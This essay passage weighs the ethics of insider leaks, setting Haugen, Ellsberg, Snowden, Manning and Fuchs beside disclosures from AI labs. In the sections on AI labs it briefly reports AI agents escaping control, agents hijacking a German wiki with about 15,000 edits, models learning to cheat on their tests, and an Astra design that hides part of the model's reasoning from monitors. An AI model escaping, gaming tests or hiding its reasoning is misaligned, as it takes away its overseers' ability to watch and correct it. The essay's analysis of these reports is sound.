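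The documents were mostly about conduct and risk. They described a system that exempted many celebrities and politicians from Facebook's normal rule enforcement. They also included research on teenagers who used Instagram, which Facebook owned. According to one internal slide, Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure applied only to girls who had already reported such problems, and published its own annotated copy of the research.

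Haugen does well on most of the theorists' conditions. She told a British parliamentary committee that she had repeatedly warned inside the company about understaffed teams. She went to officials and an established newspaper, and she soon gave her name. The Instagram research showed a risk to people outside the company that parents and legislators could not have discovered themselves.

The best objection to what she did is the quantity she leaked. Nobody needs tens of thousands of pages to report one problem, and many of those pages contained remarks that her colleagues had expected only other employees to read. Benkler would accept a bulk leak if the leaker gave it to an organisation able to handle it responsibly. The newspaper and the redactions partly meet that standard, but a narrower selection would have been fairer to her colleagues.

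Sagar's worry about hidden harm applies much less here than in Manning's case. Facebook had no secret agents whose deaths it would have to conceal. The damage was mainly to its reputation, which outsiders could see, and the company was free to answer in public. When it replied about the teenage girls, readers could compare both accounts with the research itself. The public can therefore judge a leak like this far better than a leak of intelligence files.

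A leak from an AI lab as large as Frances Haugen's from Facebook would be harder to defend. Tens of thousands of pages could easily include training methods or ways to get round a model's safeguards, and a newspaper might not recognise which passages were dangerous. A lab employee who wanted to follow Haugen's example would have to select documents much more carefully than she did, or take them to someone with the expertise to select them.

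### Did the employees agree to keep quiet?

Companies can reasonably answer the objection that nobody elected them by pointing to their employees' consent. Lab researchers chose their jobs, signed their contracts, earned a great deal and can resign. Manning, an army private, could not simply quit when she lost faith in the war. If consent creates the duty of secrecy, a lab researcher seems to have a stronger duty than she did.

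This argument does not show that companies deserve more deference than states in general. Ellsberg and Snowden, too, accepted secrecy as a condition of their work and could have quit. Consent also has limits because, as Delmas points out, the moral weight of a promise depends partly on what is promised. A gangster who swears not to report a murder, for example, has no duty to keep his word. And the people a dangerous model might harm never agreed to the company's secrecy.

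Leaving a company doesn't free someone to talk, either. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, wrote a book about her time there, and Facebook used an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting it. Transformer describes her on a London stage, miming sealed lips whenever the conversation turned to Facebook. Resigning and keeping quiet gives an employee a clean conscience about the work but leaves everyone else in danger.

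Company secrets also have some public authorisation. Elected legislators wrote the trade-secret laws, and in California they have decided what the largest AI developers must publish. An insider who releases something that legislators chose to leave private is overruling them, much as a government leaker overrules elected officials. This is a strong argument against publishing ordinary commercial information, but a weaker one against revealing a hidden danger, because legislators cannot have considered a danger that nobody told them about. Congress also left an exception in federal trade-secret law for confidential reports of lawbreaking, so it never treated a company's control over its secrets as absolute.

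On balance, a company's secrets about its own conduct and risks deserve less deference than a democratic government's properly classified ones. A government leaker has to justify overriding a decision that voters entrusted to someone else, while a lab leaker usually has to justify breaking a promise and harming a business. Those are wrongs too, but a serious danger to outsiders can outweigh them more easily. The difference nearly disappears for technical secrets that could help someone kill many people, because the likely victims have the same interest in secrecy whether a company or a government holds them.

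### Bargaining instead of leaking

In 2026 some researchers found that they could change a lab's behaviour without disclosing anything. Curi reports that competition for the best of them had pushed their pay into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and they used their scarcity as leverage when they argued with executives. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives had to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep top researchers.

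OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. Employees said they had helped push the company towards working with legislators. Anthropic researchers complicated their company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, and several publicly endorsed Jacob Coxon's concerns after he resigned. More than 1,000 lab employees signed the "pacing the frontier" petition.

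It is hard to say how much of this the researchers achieved. OpenAI said its policy positions depended mainly on what it saw in its own technology, and executives were also responding to a political backlash against AI. But one person close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which suggests the pressure was noticeable outside the company.

Bargaining has clear moral advantages over leaking. Nobody has to break a promise or risk releasing something dangerous, and the researchers know enough to argue about details. When bargaining works, it also weakens the case for a leak, since both Delmas and Walzer want people to try lawful or internal routes first. A researcher who could get a release delayed by threatening to resign would find it hard to justify giving the test results to a newspaper.

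But few employees have that much power. A company can easily replace a contractor who labels data, like the workers who saw abuse material on Grok, and a junior safety tester may be almost as easy to replace. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang the day before Curi's article appeared, and she took the dismissals as a sign that the company would tolerate only so much dissent. Bargaining had evidently not satisfied the insiders who took their fears to Axios in November.

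Researchers and executives can settle a dispute about a dangerous model without telling anyone else that the danger existed, so outsiders can't judge whether they settled it well. The researchers may well be wiser than their managers, but nobody elected them either, and many own shares in the company.

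## Which secrets do insiders release, and which do they keep?

Insiders' views about which secrets are legitimate may explain what they release. Someone acting from conscience would release a secret they think shields the organisation from judgement, and keep one they think shields the public from harm. If so, Kokotajlo told a reporter about the India test because he thought silence protected only OpenAI and Microsoft, and kept back how OpenAI trained GPT-4 because he thought spreading that knowledge might harm people.

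A simpler idea is that insiders release secrets about conduct or risk and keep technical secrets. This usually predicts the same behaviour as the hypothesis, but the hypothesis depends on what the insider believes. An engineer who thinks everyone would be safer if a model were available to all might publish its weights with a clear conscience. The hypothesis doesn't predict what an insider will do with a secret that protects both the organisation from judgement and the public from harm, or with one that protects neither, such as a launch date.

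The hypothesis is hard to test because it depends on what insiders believe, and anyone who leaks can say afterwards that they thought the material was harmless. The best evidence comes from insiders who had a secret and could have released it with little extra effort or risk, but withheld it.

### Legitimacy and workplace rules

Some general evidence suggests that people follow rules more willingly when they accept the authority behind them. *Can Businesses Effectively Regulate Employee Conduct?* (2005), by the psychologist Tom Tyler and the management scholar Steven Blader, compared two explanations of why employees obey. One was that employees expect their bosses to notice what they do and punish or reward it. The other was that employees think their bosses are entitled to make the rules (which the researchers called legitimacy) and that the company's values match their own.

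The first study surveyed 540 employees in one division of a multinational bank, who had worked there for 13 years on average. They rated how often they followed company policies, how often they did so when nobody would know, and how often they neglected the rules. According to the Institute for Public Relations' summary, *Employee Rule Adherence*, the second study covered 4,430 employees at organisations across the United States. It also asked 831 supervisors to rate their employees, because people may not describe their own rule-breaking accurately.

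Blader and Tyler describe the results in an article for NYU Stern, the business school where Blader taught. At the bank, legitimacy and shared values explained rule-following better than detection and punishment did. In the second study, both beliefs were again linked to all three kinds of behaviour, as reported by the employees themselves, and legitimacy had a somewhat stronger effect than shared values. But the expectation of getting caught also mattered this time, and detection and punishment influenced ordinary compliance more than the two beliefs did. The beliefs had more influence on whether people broke rules and whether they followed them when nobody was looking.

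Keeping a secret is much like following a rule when nobody is looking, since most leakers hope that nobody will identify them. Tyler (2005), in *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, cites an estimate from his earlier work with Blader that workplace incentives account for about a tenth of the variation in employees' behaviour. Conscience is only one of the influences that could explain the rest.

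The studies are limited as evidence about leaks because they found only correlations and neither was about secrets. Also, one statement used to measure legitimacy was "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified", and people who agree with that would be expected to obey.

A more serious limit is that the studies predict how often someone will break rules, but not which rules. They suggest that an employee who has lost faith in a lab's leaders should care less about all of the lab's rules. But Kokotajlo had lost confidence in OpenAI and, as far as anyone knows, still kept its technical secrets. Tyler offers a partial answer, arguing that people also judge individual rules, so it is harder to stop them from doing things they don't think are immoral, such as copying software illegally. An employee could likewise respect a ban on sharing model weights but ignore a ban on mentioning a skipped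 safety review.

### What Ellsberg, Snowden and Manning held back

Ellsberg said in a documentary excerpted by Democracy Now! that the Pentagon's history of the war ran to 47 volumes. He gave *The New York Times* all but the four on peace negotiations, because he did not want to get in the way of the diplomacy. He had already copied those four and was already risking life in prison, so releasing them would hardly have added to his punishment. He may also have foreseen that Nixon would blame him if talks broke down. Even so, his choice supports the hypothesis about as well as any case could, because he released the volumes that showed officials lying and kept back those whose release he thought might prolong the war.

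Ellsberg was less protective of the rest of the study. In his memoir *Secrets*, he recalls giving parts of it to researchers at a left-wing think tank who were writing a book on American involvement in Vietnam and war crimes. He also wrote later that he had copied documents about American plans for nuclear war and meant to release them after the Vietnam papers, but lost them after his brother buried them. He had held them back to avoid distracting from the Vietnam War. An insider who withholds a secret may therefore still intend to release it.

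In 2021, aged 90, Ellsberg released more classified pages, about a 1958 crisis over Taiwan in which American commanders pressed for permission to use nuclear weapons against China. The Freedom of the Press Foundation says he wanted to be charged so that he could challenge the Espionage Act in court. The pages were about officials' conduct, and after six decades they must have had little military value.

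Snowden's case is less clear because he left most of the selection to journalists. He could have put everything online himself, but Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists he chose, said in BuzzFeed News' *Greenwald* that Snowden did not want an "indiscriminate document dump". According to Techdirt's *Snowden* (2014), Snowden thought he was too close to the story to decide fairly what the public should see, and said he would probably have revealed a little less than the reporters did.

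Snowden's reasoning matches the hypothesis. In DW's *Snowden*, he argues that keeping the surveillance programmes secret was far more dangerous than disclosing them. But he gave reporters more files than he could have weighed individually, and handing a dangerous file to a journalist is already a release, because the journalist can lose a laptop or a foreign intelligence service can break into it. At most, we can say that Snowden wanted someone to keep the dangerous secrets from the public and trusted the journalists to do it.

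Some of what they published was also technical. The EFF's list of revelations includes the NSA's attacks on the encryption that protects internet traffic and its secret tapping of American companies' data links overseas. When an agency's misconduct consists of a technique, exposing the misconduct reveals something about the technique. Reporters can only limit how much, and some news organisations left specifics out of their encryption stories after officials objected.

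Manning is the hardest of the three to fit into this pattern. She told her court-martial that field reports lose their sensitivity within days, and that she thought the diplomatic cables might embarrass the United States but would not damage it. If she believed this, she thought she was releasing secrets that protected only the government's reputation. She also released nothing marked top secret, although she was cleared to read such material.

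But Manning could not have known what was in most of the 700,000 documents. The Afghan reports that WikiLeaks published included the names of people who had helped American forces, and those people had an obvious interest in secrecy. She seems to have judged whole categories of document and hoped that her judgement held for each page. The hypothesis therefore describes, at most, what she meant to do.

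### Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall

Two physicists at Los Alamos did the reverse of what the simpler version predicts, and both said they had moral reasons. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled the Nazis, joined Britain's atomic bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. In 1945 he gave the Soviets a detailed account of the American plutonium bomb. He confessed in 1950 and spent nine years in prison. Theodore Hall, a Harvard graduate, was 19 when he contacted Soviet intelligence in 1944. American codebreakers later identified him, but the government never charged him.

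Fuchs said that he had trusted Soviet policy completely and believed the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union destroy each other. Hall gave a less partisan reason, saying in the 1990s that he had feared what the United States might do after the war if nobody else had the bomb. Neither man seems to have spied for money, and both took enormous risks.

Fuchs gave his reasons only after investigators had begun to question him, and Hall gave his half a century after the event. If those reasons are true, both men gave away the most dangerous technical secret of their time because they thought keeping it was more dangerous. Their case is strictly consistent with the hypothesis, since they did not believe the secrecy protected the public, but it contradicts the simpler idea that people of conscience keep technical secrets. It also shows that the hypothesis predicts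 little about someone whose politics are unknown, since Joseph Rotblat objected to the same project but told the Soviets nothing.

Fuchs said in his confession that at first he had passed on mainly his own work, and that describing the plutonium bomb was the worst thing he had done. After he returned to Britain and began to doubt Soviet policy, he started to withhold some information. This suggests that insiders consider who will receive a secret as well as what it contains.

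An AI researcher could reason as Hall did. If they think the greatest danger is that one company or country will control powerful AI, they might conclude that giving its methods to a competitor makes the world safer. Hall later admitted he had been wrong about the Soviet state, more than forty years after the Soviet Union got the bomb.

### Disclosures from AI labs

Insiders at AI labs, like those at the Pentagon, have mostly disclosed what their organisations did or knew. The table classifies nine of the better-known disclosures.

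| When | What came out | Kind of secret |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The existence of Q*, an OpenAI research project | Technical, but very general |
| May 2024 | OpenAI's exit agreements | Conduct |
| June 2024 | The India test, described by Kokotajlo | Conduct |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's shorter safety tests | Conduct and risk |
| Late 2025 | An OpenAI executive's message to staff about limits on research | Conduct |
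| Summer 2026 | An OpenAI staff member's remark about earlier escapes by AI agents | Conduct and risk |
| September 2026 | The design of OpenAI's Astra model and its effect on monitoring | Technical and risk |
| October 2026 | Whatever three dismissed researchers allegedly shared | Unknown |
| November 2026 | Fears about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI | Risk |

Six of the nine cases in the table were purely about conduct or risk. That proportion isn't a reliable estimate for leaks in general, because these are prominent cases and most were already part of a public argument about safety. The table leaves out thefts such as Linwei Ding's, and the posting of LLaMA's weights. Including them would add technical secrets but nobody known to have acted from conscience. The table also leaves out business news, which the hypothesis doesn't cover.

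Even the Q* reports revealed little. They said that some staff had warned OpenAI's board about a discovery, and that the system could solve certain school-level mathematics problems. A rival would have learned that OpenAI was excited about reasoning, but not how to copy the work.

A leaked Slack message about OpenAI's research shows how narrow a disclosure can be. Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's complaint that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. The next year, after a researcher named Cunningham resigned over the same issue, someone let WIRED see a Slack message to staff from Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, Kwon wrote that OpenAI had to take responsibility for outcomes because it was putting AI into the world as well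 as studying it. OpenAI denied suppressing research. Readers could judge from the message how the company thought about publication, but it contained nothing anyone could use to build AI.

The remark about earlier escapes revealed even less, with no dates or methods. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter to Sam Altman that quotes it from *Time*. The staff member said that, to outsiders, the Hugging Face breach looked like a warning shot, but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". This was still enough for the senator to demand a list of every such incident.

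Some of the sources for the Axios story evidently knew a good deal about models far more powerful than any on sale. But Mills prints only technical explanations that researchers had discussed openly for years, such as that models trained by trial and error learn to cheat on their tests. Either the sources withheld the details or Mills left them out.

The October 2026 case cannot count for or against the hypothesis, because OpenAI has not said what the three researchers allegedly shared.

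### The Astra article

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. Broadly, the model could do part of its reasoning without writing it out. Safety researchers rely on written reasoning to notice when a model is planning something it shouldn't, and investigators had used such reasoning to work out what happened in the Hugging Face breach.

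This secret was both technical and about risk, because outsiders could not judge whether OpenAI was making its models harder to monitor without knowing something about how it built them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*). A week later, Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI how it had assessed the change's effect on oversight.

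OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said that the article had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited its use of the technique so that people could still follow the model's reasoning. In Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), Pachocki says he wants to prevent a race towards unmonitorable models "kicked off by confused reporting". OpenAI had an obvious interest in blaming the reporters. But according to Senator Blumenthal's office, the company itself called Astra "less monitorable" at launch, so the concern had some basis.

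The worry about a race is more serious, and OpenAI's critics shared part of it. Several safety experts told Kahn they were less afraid of Astra than of other companies following OpenAI's example and going further. Publishing what OpenAI has done, and that it works, could speed this up. But flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old* points out that the basic method was already in published research, so the leak revealed OpenAI's decision to use the method rather than the method itself. Rivals could still learn from that decision, since a leading lab's choices show which published ideas are worth the money.

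The source's identity and motive are unknown. Korbak and colleagues say they had no reason to leak the story, because it undermined their attempts to get companies to agree on limits to unmonitorable designs. They were under suspicion when they wrote this. But they had started a cross-industry paper on the value of monitoring before they joined OpenAI, so they did not invent the concern after their dismissal.

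Their argument is a good example of keeping a secret because releasing it might hurt the public. It doesn't prove their innocence, because people who care that much about monitoring would also have a reason to expose a company that was weakening it. Two equally conscientious colleagues could have disagreed about whether to tell the reporters, and the hypothesis doesn't predict which of them would have done so.

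### Other explanations for the same pattern

Insiders may have kept technical secrets for reasons unrelated to what they consider legitimate. Each explanation implies at least one prediction that the others do not.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Perceived legitimacy | Insiders hold back dangerous material even when releasing it would add nothing to their punishment |
| Fear of trade-secret suits | Insiders release technical secrets once they feel safe from being traced and sued |
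| Limited access | Insiders who can reach both kinds of secret release both |
| What reporters want | Sources hand over technical secrets that never appear in print |
| Hiring | Technical secrets reach rival labs along with the people who know them |

Limited access is the weakest explanation for why AI insiders keep technical secrets. Someone who works on policy may have no training methods to leak, but William Saunders said hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4, and there is no public sign that any of them leaked it. This is only weak evidence, because exploiting a security hole takes more nerve than repeating what one heard in a meeting. Suchir Balaji is a better example because he already knew valuable technical details from helping to gather GPT-4's training data, yet his public essay argued about copyright instead. Access does help explain Manning, who copied whole databases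 largely because she could reach them.

Reporters shape what the public sees. Readers of a general newspaper want to know whether a chief executive lied, and most would not finish an article about training methods. But some outlets do want technical secrets. *The Information*, which sells subscriptions to people in the technology industry, printed the Astra story. In the national-security cases, reporters often wanted more than their sources would release. Ellsberg let Neil Sheehan of *The New York Times* read the Pentagon Papers but not copy them. According to The Intercept (2023), Sheehan lied to him and then called his bureau chief to say "I got it all". Sheehan would surely have liked the negotiation volumes too, but Ellsberg kept them back.

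The prediction about unpublished secrets fits Snowden's case, since the journalists he worked with received far more technical material than they published. It is unknown whether AI reporters also hold unpublished technical material. If they do, the table of AI disclosures reflects what editors chose to publish more than what insiders chose to release.

Hiring probably explains much of why technical secrets seldom reach the press. An engineer who wants to profit from knowing a training method has little reason to go to a reporter, because a competitor will pay much more to hire someone who understands it. Under California law, companies generally can't stop staff from joining a rival, and people who leave take what they have learned with them. *Inside OpenAI’s Raid on Thinking Machines Lab* describes how OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had left in late 2024 and co-founded a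 competing company. Such moves are lawful and do not imply that anyone took a secret, whereas the conduct xAI alleges against Xuechen Li would be unlawful.

But hiring explains only the choices of people who want to use what they know. It doesn't explain why anyone would reveal a conduct secret, or why someone already talking to a reporter about safety would leave out the technical part. It also can't explain Ellsberg's case, since no rival employer was trying to hire him for his knowledge of peace talks.

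Fear is hard to distinguish from conscience when an AI employee leaks. Releasing a training method risks a trade-secret suit, while describing a skipped review risks less, so a frightened person and a principled one would often make the same choice. The motives are easier to distinguish in national security, because the Espionage Act can punish the release of defence secrets whether or not they reveal wrongdoing. Someone who has already decided to leak a classified history therefore has no strong reason to withhold four volumes of it out of fear.

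The "right to warn" letter offers a similar test for AI insiders, because its signatories asked companies for new freedoms but still accepted that staff should protect trade secrets. If only fear had stopped them from revealing technical secrets, they could have asked for protection for that too. They may have accepted the limit to look reasonable, but it is also what we would expect if they thought such secrecy was proper.

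Some evidence supports the prediction that insiders disclose more when they are less likely to be caught. The people who talked about Q* and Astra have stayed anonymous, while insiders who gave their names disclosed almost nothing technical. But anonymous leakers may still be identified, since OpenAI has a tool for finding them. Published reports also include many anonymous sources, such as those who spoke to Axios, without any technical secrets from them.

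Fear better explains why insiders stay silent. OpenAI said nothing about its agents' hijacking of the German wiki before two outside researchers found some 15,000 edits there, The Next Web reports. The secret was embarrassing to OpenAI and useless to anyone who wanted to build a model, so under the hypothesis a conscientious insider would release it. No insider is known to have told a reporter before the researchers found the edits. Perhaps very few people knew, or those who did assumed that OpenAI would eventually announce it. It is just as likely that some of them thought the public ought to know but were afraid of losing their jobs. Insiders' views on legitimate secrecy seem to affect what they say once they decide to talk, but often aren't enough to make them talk.
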